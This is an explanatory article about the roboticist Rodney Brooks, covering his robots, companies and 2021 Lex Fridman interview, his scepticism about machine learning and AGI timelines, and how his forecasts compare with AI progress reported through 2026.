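# Rodney Brooks on Robotics and AGI Timelines: Lex Fridman Podcast #217 and His Record as a Forecaster

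## Who Rodney Brooks is and what the 2021 interview covered

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist, a former director of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a co-founder of iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He has long been sceptical about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. On 3 September 2021 Lex Fridman released a two-and-a-half-hour conversation with him, *Rodney Brooks* (2021), as episode 217 of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

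The science podcast Huberman Lab, in *Dr. Lex Fridman*, introduced Fridman as an MIT research scientist and an expert on AI and robotics. At the start of the Brooks interview, Fridman told his listeners that he agreed with some of Brooks's criticisms of AI and disagreed with others, and he spends a good part of the interview challenging him.

The conversation opens with Brooks's first robots and turns to brains and computers just before the half-hour mark. That part lasts thirty-three minutes and contains most of the argument about machine learning. Brooks and Fridman then discuss self-driving cars for twenty minutes. A section titled "Believing in the impossible" follows, and then they turn to the predictions with dates attached that Brooks has scored in public since 2018. They spend nearly half an hour after that on iRobot and a later company, Rethink Robotics. The running order on the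 Lex Fridman Podcast website lists the remaining topics as MIT, advice for young people and the meaning of life.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary among forecasters. Brooks gives no date for it in the interview. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. Training it on examples adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for success. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fridman brought up GPT-3, an LLM from the company OpenAI, more than a year before ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public. Current chatbots and AI agents use the same kind of model.

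Brooks was 66 when the episode came out. He told Fridman that as a boy in Adelaide he built a simple learning machine from an ice cube tray, with nails for electrodes, and that at twelve he used old telephone switches to build a machine that never lost at tic-tac-toe. He studied mathematics, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and went on to teach at MIT. By 2021 he was working more than full time at his newest company, Robust.AI, and had put aside a half-written book on whether computation is the right metaphor for the mind.

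### Robots that react to the world

Brooks became known for a series of papers, published between 1986 and 1991, on how to control a mobile robot. In the usual method at the time, a perception program turned sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene, a reasoning program used that description to work out a plan, and the motors then carried out the plan. The plan depended on the description, which in a real room was always incomplete and soon out of date.

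His alternative was to drop the central description and have the robot keep sensing its surroundings. Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model" because it is always current and contains every detail. This works if the robot senses the right things often enough. He built the control program in layers, each of which connects sensing to movement and produces a whole behaviour by itself. A builder gets the lowest layer working, leaves it in place and adds another on top. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

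His first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of behaviours simple enough to follow in full:

- *Avoid.* Allen measured distances by sonar. The program treated every echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, so that something half a metre off pushed four times as hard as something a metre off. It added up the pushes and, if the total passed a threshold, drove the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if anything stood right in front of it.
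- *Wander.* About every ten seconds this layer generated a random heading and added it to the pushes from nearby objects. The sum replaced the output of the avoidance layer, while the stopping reflex went on working unchanged.
- *Explore.* This layer used the sonar to pick out a distant place and set a heading towards it, overriding the random one. Obstacles could still push Allen off course, so the layer tracked the distance and direction that the robot had actually travelled and sent down corrections.

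With only the lowest layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away without hitting anything. With all three layers running, it crossed rooms and went round obstacles, though its program contained no map or route. The method also needed very little computing power. Two toy cars that Brooks's group built, Tom and Jerry, could chase a moving object and stop short of it, and their entire program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

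In a passage that *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces, Brooks said he rejected the representations of traditional AI and explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed for partial models of the world. He was denying a common reading of his work, that he opposed internal models of any kind. Engineers who tried to build on his design raised a more damaging criticism. Because the upper layers interfere with the lower ones, a small change at the bottom could force them to redo the whole controller, and there seemed to be a limit to what the robots could do. Brooks himself wrote in the 1990 paper that neither the traditional school nor his own seemed close to general-purpose, human-level intelligence.

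### iRobot and the fifty-cent computer

In 1989, Brooks and Colin Angle, then a new MIT graduate, helped start a small-rover project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that led to Sojourner, the rover that drove on Mars in 1997. They then founded the company that became iRobot with Helen Greiner, also from MIT, to send robots elsewhere in the solar system, but that plan did not become a business. By Brooks's count on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the company went through 14 failed business models before 2002, when it had two successes.

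One was the Roomba. Electrolux already sold a robot vacuum cleaner, the Trilobite, for about 2,000 euros, which the iRobot team thought no ordinary household would pay. They decided to sell theirs at a profit for $200 in shops, which left roughly 50 cents for the computer. Brooks extended his trips to Asia to visit small chip firms in Taiwan and Hong Kong, including suppliers to the makers of handheld games and musical birthday cards. These firms stripped as much as they could out of a standard processor. Brooks had to find out what they had removed, and he rejected chips that could no longer respond properly to outside signals. He accepted one from Winbond that had 512 bytes of working memory, enough to hold about eighty words of English text.

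iRobot's board agreed to a production run for Christmas 2002. The managers built 70,000 machines, three times what the board had authorised, put them on sale on 18 September and sold every one by Christmas. These figures are Brooks's own. The story of the chip probably owes less to memory than the rest, since a lawsuit had recently sent him back through his emails from the 1990s.

The years after the Roomba's launch matter at least as much for his later caution. Brooks stayed for another nine years while the company looked for a second home robot that would sell as well as the Roomba, but it never found one. Nineteen years after the launch, he told Fridman that the Roomba was still the main product. He expects robots to help old people at home because there will be too few young people to do the work, but he said in 2021 that no robot was yet capable enough to make this economical.

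### The robots at Fukushima

When asked what made him proudest at iRobot, Brooks named the company's work at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant rather than the Roomba. Three reactors there melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay on his blog, describes iRobot's response. The company donated six robots, knowing that radiation would make them impossible to retrieve, and sent staff to train the plant's operators. Four were 18-kilogram PackBots, each with a long arm. They opened doors, read radiation levels and sent back pictures of pipes and of analogue pressure dials that nobody could safely approach. Sometimes they worked in pairs, with one relaying the other's radio signal. The other two robots were heavier, and they cleared debris and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner.

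Brooks credited the robots' success to field experience, a deliberately mundane explanation. About 6,500 of iRobot's machines had gone to Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to deal with roadside bombs, so by 2011 the company had nine years of experience with what breaks in heat, dust and rubble. The robots' AI was modest: operators chose where the robots went and guided them through opening each door, while the onboard software built maps, righted a robot that had tumbled and retraced its path if it lost contact. Brooks contrasted them with the walking humanoids that Japanese companies showed to visiting presidents. About six people controlled those humanoids from offstage, he wrote, and their props were placed to the millimetre.

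Brooks supports his account of the PackBots by quoting the Japanese roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro, who thought the plant's cold shutdown would have come considerably later without them. But when Brooks told Fridman that the Japanese robots "couldn't do a thing", he must have meant the celebrated humanoids, because Tadokoro sent in his own robots later that year, and they climbed steep stairs and rubble that the PackBots could not.

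### Rethink Robotics and the $3,000 arm

Brooks started Rethink in 2008, and it is the failure he described in most detail on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He wanted to make a $3,000 robot arm that was safe enough to work beside people, and sell it to businesses that had never owned one. Factory arms cost far more and worked inside cages. A plastic arm did not need to last the 35,000 hours industrial buyers expected, because at $3,000 a customer could treat it as a running cost and replace it.

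The plan relied on force control. Suppose an arm has to fit a block into a corner. Under position control, a fixture holds everything in a set position and the arm moves to programmed coordinates. If the corner is a few millimetres out, the arm misses or jams. Under force control, the arm slides the block until it senses contact with one wall, then along that wall until it senses the other. People do it this way, and it doesn't require great accuracy. To sense the forces, Rethink used series elastic actuators, which are joints with a spring between the motor and the arm. The spring's stretch shows how hard the arm is pressing.

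The prototype worked reasonably well, but design changes then raised the price. Plastic gears turn unevenly, and the control engineers complained that this "torque ripple" made forces very hard to regulate. A mechanical engineer proposed metal gears and promised them in six weeks, but they took two years. The chief executive then decided that the robot needed two arms, and the product, Baxter, came out at $25,000.

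At that price, the only interested buyers were factories that already had robots. They were used to arms that return to the same point within a tenth of a millimetre, and they asked why Baxter did not. Brooks told them that force control made this precision unnecessary, but he could not persuade them. So Rethink built a more precise, single-armed robot for $35,000. Its new gearbox also had torque ripple, the problem that had led the engineers to abandon plastic gears, and they spent another two years on it. "I let myself be talked out of what I wanted to do," said Brooks, who still thought a $5,000 arm had been possible.

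Rethink lost $150 million of its investors' money. Brooks blamed the company's closure on repeated failures to sell it. He said every group of buyers had Chinese money, and each time the bankers warned at the last minute that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, would not approve the sale. By his account, one of the final two bidders drove off the other with legal threats and a higher offer, withdrew once Rethink had run out of cash, and then bought the assets for a thirtieth of what it had offered a week earlier. He did not name either bidder.

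The trade publication The Robot Report put more weight on the product, reporting that the springs in the joints made the robots less precise. Brooks described the same defect but thought customers were wrong to mind it. The German automation group HAHN acquired the rights to Sawyer, the one-armed robot, and reworked it, but industrial buyers still showed little interest. *Rethink Robotics shuts down* (Demaitre, 2025) reports that the revived Rethink closed as well. This second failure, under different owners, suggests that the collapsed sale was not the main problem. The failure has no bearing on the $3,000 arm, which nobody ever put on the market.

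Some of Rethink's ideas outlasted the company. Brooks was proudest that its robots could work outside cages and that workers could teach them new tasks without writing code. Other manufacturers now advertise both features. When asked why robot companies fail so often, he said that founders overestimate what they can deliver, customers will not accept the prices, and it is hard to get people to adopt anything new. He said he had suffered from all three problems.

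### iRobot and Robust.AI since the interview

Fridman introduced iRobot in 2021 as one of the most successful robotics companies ever. Amazon later agreed to buy it, but the deal collapsed, as Bloomberg Law's *iRobot Shareholders Drop Lawsuit Against Execs After Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions. In December 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy under a plan that wiped out its shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025). On 23 January 2026 iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, the Chinese firm that had been its main manufacturer and lender, now owned all of it. By Brooks's account, Chinese money had scared buyers away from Rethink, but it kept iRobot in business. The arrangement includes a separate American subsidiary to protect customers' data.

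iRobot still makes Roombas. Davis (2026), in *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models*, covered two that went on show in September at $900 and $1,200, and found that they sounded much like every other robot vacuum from China. Brooks's remark that the company had not found its next home robot has held for five more years. He had left long before the bankruptcy, so it says little about his own management.

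Robust.AI, founded in 2019, set out to give robots common sense, as Fridman put it. Its product is narrower, a warehouse cart called Carter that steers itself by camera and that workers can also push by hand. In August 2026 the company reported more than 100 Carters in use and said the number was doubling every six months (*Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar*, 2026). DHL's logistics arm is a customer. A hundred carts in seven years is a slow start compared with 70,000 Roombas in one autumn, although warehouse operators buy in small lots. One order listed in Robust.AI's *Press Releases* in July was for 24 robots across two sites. Brooks was the company's chief technology officer in October 2024, but the August 2026 announcement does not name him.

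## What Brooks and Fridman disagreed about: how far machine learning is from general intelligence

Fridman asked Brooks early on whether machines can think. Brooks said they certainly can, since people are machines and people think, and he called any other view "a little ludicrous". He doubts whether people are clever enough to build such a machine. Both men therefore accept that AGI is possible in principle, but they disagreed about how far machine learning had come toward it.

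### Whether the brain computes

The book that Brooks had put aside questions the idea that thinking is computation. Its argument begins in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who filled in numerical tables with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Alan Turing had to define a mechanical procedure to prove that none could answer a certain question in logic, and he modelled his definition on those clerks. He had only intuition to show that it covered every such procedure. Brooks said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a standard textbook from forty years later still relied on intuition for this claim. By then silicon chips had made Turing's kind of computation enormously useful, and it had become the main metaphor in AI, neuroscience and artificial life.

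Brooks gave two examples of physical processes that get a result without computing it. A rocket reaches orbit, and nobody describes its flight as a calculation. When a drum is struck, some points on its skin stay still while the rest vibrates. A computer can calculate where those points are, but the drum settles into the pattern without calculating anything. If brains work like the drum, a computer program may be the wrong thing to build. Brooks says he wishes he knew what the brain does instead of computing.

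Brooks conceded a lot in the drum example by accepting that a computer can locate the still points to any precision. The computer can therefore match the drum by a different method, and a program might match a brain in the same way. To rule that out, he would need to name a mental ability that no computation can reproduce, and he did not. His point works better as a warning that a program may need a lot of computation to reproduce what a brain gets easily from its physics.

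Brooks had a related doubt about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He said that people keep part of their thinking outside their heads, a practice that began with notches cut in bones, and that they share the resulting tools. A single network would have no such connection with the world, even if it had read all of literature. Fridman agreed that some of human intelligence probably lies in interactions between people. Brooks's objection fairly described the models of 2021. Engineers have since met much of it by giving AI agents tools to keep notes, run programs and check their proofs.

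### Labels, bodies and evolution

Brooks argued that every intelligence we know of perceives the world and acts in it, and that perceiving takes more than recognising pictures. He pointed to a blue box on the table. The light that reaches the eye is not enough to determine the box's colour, so the brain also uses the surroundings and what it knows about objects. A network can label photographs without doing this, but a couple of marks on a stop sign can make it report a different sign, even though the sign is still plainly red.

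Brooks distinguishes labelling images from solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside a program comes to be connected with the thing it stands for. When neural networks began labelling images well, people told him that they had solved the grounding problem. He replied that they had solved labelling, and only to some percentage of accuracy.

Brooks once shared an office with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave his name to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are harder for machines than chess or calculation. Brooks doesn't see this as a paradox, because the newer abilities rest on much older ones. By his figures, many-celled animals took 600 million years to evolve perception and movement, while language took at most a couple of hundred thousand years and agriculture is 10,000 years old. He thinks the founders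 of AI misjudged which abilities were hard because they were bright students who were good at chess and integrals, and so took those as the measure of intelligence. They assumed seeing was easy because any baby could do it.

But evolutionary time is only a rough guide to engineering difficulty. Sight is far older than language, yet neural networks became good at labelling photographs in 2012, about ten years before they could hold a useful conversation. Brooks told Fridman that the networks' results on ImageNet, a large test set of labelled photographs, were shocking. He could reply that labelling a photograph is not the same as seeing, but his argument would then depend on grounding, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a machine has it.

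### The child and the lock

Brooks's favourite evidence against reinforcement learning was his grandson's behaviour. At sixteen months, in a house he had never visited, the boy went up to a window with an unfamiliar handle, turned the handle with one hand and pushed the window with the other. At eighteen months he explored a set of different locks. Brooks contrasted this with robot arms at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which were bashing about to learn how to act when he visited. The arms were Sawyers, from his own company, but they were in the next room and the staff would not let him see them.

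In the interview, Brooks said that the boy did not try things at random. He was more careful in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), where he wrote that the boy did apply "seemingly random forces and motions", much as a learning machine would, but only to the lock. The boy ignored the rest of the door, apart from pulling it to check whether it would open. Brooks estimated that this cut the number of things to try roughly a hundredfold. His written argument is better because he accepts that children learn by trial and error and points out that the machines lacked a sense of where to look.

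Fridman replied that the boy had probably failed many times with other handles when nobody was watching. He said the boy might also have been running thousands of trials in his imagination, using a model of the world, without being aware of it. Brooks said this was possible but that he would be "incredibly surprised".

Developers of large language models have since arrived at their own filter. They train a model on text before applying reinforcement learning, so its first attempts at a problem are already sensible. This supports Brooks's view that blind trial and error is a poor way to learn. But he wanted researchers to work out mechanisms for attention and common sense and build them in, whereas the filter came mostly from more data and bigger networks. The filter has so far helped much less with robot hands.

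### Go, self-play and scale

Fridman's strongest argument came from games. When he first took up AI, people thought the board game Go was out of reach for computers. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, and its successor AlphaZero did so without studying any human games. It learned by self-play, in which the program plays against itself and adjusts its network towards the moves that lead to wins. Fridman was surprised that this worked at all.

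Brooks was not, because the technique was old. Donald Michie had described reinforcement learning in 1961 and soon had a computer learning tic-tac-toe by self-play. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned on IBM's production line, where new computers had to run for a week before they shipped, which gave him more computing power than anyone else in the world. Fridman answered that he finds an idea beautiful only once it delivers what it promised, and gave reusable rockets as another example.

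The history supports Fridman here. Brooks said that Samuel's program could beat the world champion, but it never reached that level. No program won the world title at draughts until Chinook did in 1994. If the idea was there in 1961 and the results took decades of engineering and far more computing power, then much of the progress came from scale.

Brooks's stronger point was that AlphaGo's skill was narrow. Soon after it appeared, he asked people at DeepMind how it would have done on a 21-by-21 board instead of the usual 19-by-19. They told him it would fail totally, whereas a human player would carry on. Fridman replied that DeepMind's later systems were more general, and this limit did prove temporary. KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, trained on boards of several sizes and plays well on all of them.

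The weakness behind the example lasted longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to steer KataGo into a blunder that ordinary players would not make. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, and a human expert could learn the trick and win without a computer's help. So a program could play far better than any person without understanding something basic about the game, which is close to what Brooks had been saying.

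Brooks also objected that a Go position has a short, complete description, while a robot has to extract its own description from a messy world. Fridman agreed, and said that robotics is much harder than chess. He did not think DeepMind was close to solving intelligence, but could not rule out that it was about ten years away. Brooks thought a great deal was probably still missing. He said that every few years someone announces that "now we've got it", and that he had seen this often enough to expect it to keep happening.

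### GPT-3, AlphaFold and the verdict on 2020

Brooks told Fridman that nothing surprising had happened in AI in 2020. That was the year of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Brooks had dismissed both in his January 2021 post.

There he called GPT-3 one of the year's "overhyped stupidities" and compared it to a ouija board, in which people see whatever they wish. He thought its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. He also traced it back to a machine that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described in 1956, which would appear to think by looking up a stored reply to every possible input. A reader objected in the comments that training the network is the hard part. The comparison is also weak because no computer could store a reply to every possible conversation, so a program that handles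 new sentences must be doing something other than looking up replies. Brooks's dismissal of GPT-3 has held up worse than his other judgements in this dispute, since less than two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on an improved GPT-3.

Brooks was more careful about AlphaFold. In the post he wrote that it was very good on some proteins and very poor on others, and that nobody could tell which were which without already knowing the answer. By the interview he said he was surprised by how many it got right, which is hard to reconcile with a year of no surprises. He still thought it had limited use, but said a tool DeepMind had released a few weeks earlier might change that.

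The AlphaFold database, which DeepMind and its partners opened in July 2021, gives a confidence score for each part of every predicted protein structure, so biologists can see which parts to trust. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counted more than two million users in 190 countries. Brooks had doubted that AlphaFold would revolutionise drug discovery. The prize does not settle whether it will, because knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a drug.

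### Whether the impossible needs believers

Fridman worried that Brooks's harshness about hype could discourage people from trying difficult things, and asked whether achieving the "impossible" requires believing that it is possible. Brooks agreed that belief matters, pointing out that only 66 years separated the first powered flight from the Moon landing and that iRobot had needed some faith to launch the Roomba. He said he was harsh only on people who were not doing the work themselves and who took each advance as proof that the rest would follow.

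Fridman mentioned that one of the Wright brothers had stopped believing in flight not long before they achieved it. The example weakens his case, since the brothers kept building anyway.

Elon Musk was the harder example. Brooks admired SpaceX, which he thought had combined proven technologies: rockets that land upright, steering fins from the 1960s and reusable vehicles. Nobody had demonstrated most of what Hyperloop, Musk's scheme for very fast travel through tubes, would need. Brooks complained that Musk talks about both kinds of project in the same way. Fridman replied that ambitious deadlines get the best work out of people even when they are likely to miss them. Brooks partly agreed, but said that overreaching demoralises a team and that such promises also move share prices. The two were partly discussing different questions, since belief helps the person doing the work without giving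 an outsider any reason to expect the result by a particular date.

### Proofs and paid work in 2026

Fridman's strongest support has since come from mathematics. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is intractable. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz,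 told him that the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. She had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859, was proved on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's Claude models as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner on the evening of 19 November had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away.

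A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Some of these results involved more human guidance than others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

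Brooks had described GPT-3's output as a rehash of what it had seen. Rehashing can't explain a result such as the one OpenAI announced on 24 November about multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The work needed to multiply them grows as a power of their size, and OpenAI's model proved that the best possible power is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many experts had been extremely confident it was 2. Aaronson had doubted them, but had expected a proof of anything above 2 to be about as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

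Progress on ordinary paid work has also been quick, though less complete. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It still fell short on more than half of the projects, all of which a person can do at a computer.

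These results most weaken Brooks's doubts about computation, because ordinary digital computers have now produced mathematics that the best human minds could not, however the brain works. They also undercut his argument from experience that each wave of excitement will end like the last. They don't test his argument about grounding, because formal rules completely define the objects in a Lean proof. They fit his account of evolution, which implies that proofs should be easier for machines than opening an unfamiliar window.

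Aaronson is impatient with sceptics who dismiss each new achievement and ask about the next one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he traced the first signs of the current advances back to AlphaGo. His criticism applies only partly to Brooks, who had stressed perception and movement for decades and so isn't changing his standard when he points to them now. But when Fridman pressed him on AlphaZero, Brooks suggested that chess is easy and that people think too highly of themselves. If he said the same about a machine solving the Riemann hypothesis, hardly any intellectual achievement could count as evidence against his view. His appeal to physical skills also has a weakness, because a machine might meet a purely cognitive definition of AGI and still have trouble with a door handle.

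### Current forecasts of AGI

Fridman offered ten years as a possibility, not a forecast, and that period would end in 2031. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

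In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs. These dates are about twenty years later than Legg's, partly because the definitions differ. A system could match a typical person at most mental tasks long before it outperformed nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants at their jobs. Brooks's argument about bodies explains little of the difference, because the panel's milestone excludes mainly physical work.

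## Brooks's seven common errors in predicting AI

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), written four years before the interview, describes seven mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. Brooks posted the essay on his blog on 7 September 2017, and MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version a month later. In it, he criticized a news story that claimed robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to the story, the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks countered that no robots were doing this work yet and that no one had given a realistic demonstration of them doing it. When a reader brought up robot lawnmowers, he replied that he had owned one in about 2000 and that commercial groundskeeping is a different job.

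Brooks had four predictions in mind. The first is that AGI will arrive. The second is the Singularity, the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself at a runaway pace. The third is that very capable machines will pursue goals that conflict with human values, and the fourth is that they will come to hate people and destroy them. Brooks thought AGI was much further off than most pundits believed, and he had little patience with the other three predictions.

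Brooks's seven errors can be used to test the arguments for a forecast. If someone expects AGI by 2030 because a curve keeps rising, and there is no reason for it to keep rising, the forecast is unsupported. AGI might still arrive by 2030 for some other reason. The list also gives no reason to expect a later date, so Brooks needs separate evidence for his view that AGI is far away.

### Amara's law and imagined magic

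Roy Amara, who co-founded the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto, held that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks illustrates this with GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to help its forces place bombs precisely. The military first used the system in battle in 1991, did not generally accept it until the early 2000s, and repeatedly came close to cancelling it. By 2017 GPS synchronised the electricity grid, timed high-frequency trades, tracked people on parole and helped determine which seed farmers planted where.

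Brooks thinks people overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017. He also thinks they are probably underestimating its long-run effects, which he expects to be large. But Amara's law has no timescale, so anyone who applied it in 2017 would have been right to discount promises for 2018 but could not have worked out whether 2026 belonged to the short run or the long run. A reader also pointed out that the history of GPS, which started slowly and then grew beyond anyone's predictions, looks a lot like the exponential progress that Brooks warns against later in the essay.

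The second error is to treat future technology as magic. Brooks draws on Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present-day chapel of his old Cambridge college and handing him an iPhone, which plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton understood light, but he lived a century before Michael Faraday's work on electricity, so he would not know the phone's limits. Prisms work forever, so he might not guess that the phone needs recharging. He might also think that a device that makes light without fire could turn lead into gold.

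Brooks says people talk about future AI in the same way. When he questions whether anyone should fear it, they tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be. He cannot refute this, because they have not said what specific properties it will have.

That is a fair complaint, but people who don't know a technology's limits can also expect too little of it. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that the phone lets him talk to people anywhere in the world, and presumably he would not. Brooks adds that nothing in the universe is without limit, but a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be finite. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put an argument very similar to Brooks's on a list of those that "hardly merit refutation", though he did not name Brooks.

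### Performance, competence and suitcase words

Brooks distinguishes performance, which is doing one task well, from competence, which is having the wider abilities of a person who does it well. If a stranger looks at a photograph and says that it shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of these questions. They were still useful to search engines, which show several results and let the user pick the right one.

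Current chatbots can answer all of Brooks's frisbee questions, so the example is out of date. His warning still applies, as the Go program that lost to a simple trick showed. It also applies to failures. In 2024 people mocked chatbots that could not count the r's in "strawberry", although the same chatbots wrote working computer programs. A person who failed at the first task would be unlikely to manage the second, but that inference is unreliable for machines. Brooks's rule is therefore a reason for forecasters to test a system on the task they care about, not to assume that it will fail.

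One reader doubted that the rule held even for people. A toddler may correctly call one thing purple and another blue, then stare blankly when asked the colour of a third. Brooks answered that he meant adults.

The fourth error comes from what Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called suitcase words, which are words such as "learning" that people pack with many different meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, for example, is not much like learning a tune. Brooks lists two dozen verbs, including "see", "reason" and "understand", that researchers had applied to machines in a very narrow sense. A press office then drops the qualification, and readers imagine that the machine has the full human ability.

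Brooks caught Fridman doing this on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Brooks had compared surprise at AlphaZero's chess with surprise that a computer can do a billion sums a second, and Fridman said that a system able to learn seemed different to him. "Now you're getting into one of the deadly sins," Brooks replied. He said that finding his way around a city, playing chess and riding a bicycle had each taken a different kind of learning. Fridman tried a loose definition, in which a dumb system becomes smart over time. By the end of the exchange, this had narrowed to a system that gets better at one thing, by some measure and under some conditions.

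Fridman could have described what surprised him about AlphaZero without the word "learn" and kept most of his point. The 2017 essay also made the factual claim that machine learning needed a custom structure and specially prepared data for every new kind of problem. That described the field well at the time, but it does not describe large language models, since a single model can translate, write code and work on proofs. Whether such a model learns as a child does is a separate question from how soon it will do a given job.

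### Exponentials

Brooks's best example comes from his years running CSAIL, when he had to raise money for more than 90 research groups. To show sponsors how quickly technology was changing, he used the storage on an iPod that cost about $400. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 164,000 gigabytes by 2017, which is 640 times the 256 gigabytes in that year's best iPhone, and that phone cost more than $400.

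iPod storage stopped growing because 160 gigabytes already held any reasonable person's whole music collection, and customers had no reason to pay for more. Brooks lists saturated demand as one of three ways an exponential can fail. The growth can also reach a physical limit, or it may never have been exponential.

In 1965 Gordon Moore had four data points for the number of components on a chip, one fewer than Brooks had for iPods. Moore projected the trend forward ten years and it lasted fifty, though the doubling time lengthened. No one could have known from the numbers alone which trend would last. Brooks explains that Moore's law lasted because a chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons without changing the answer, until quantum effects got in the way.

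He saw no such process behind AI. Deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and nobody had predicted when it would, so he called it an isolated event. Similar events might follow, but no law determined how often. On the Singularity, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He therefore thought it absurd to expect AI to improve AI.

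That part of the essay has aged worst. Models now write code professionally, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether they are speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in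 training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

So AI progress may now have the kind of driving process that Brooks said it lacked, in which better models help people build the next ones. But one doubling of speed doesn't amount to runaway progress, which would require each improvement to speed up the work enough to bring about the next. METR's evidence covers too short a period to show that happening, and much of it concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning closely.

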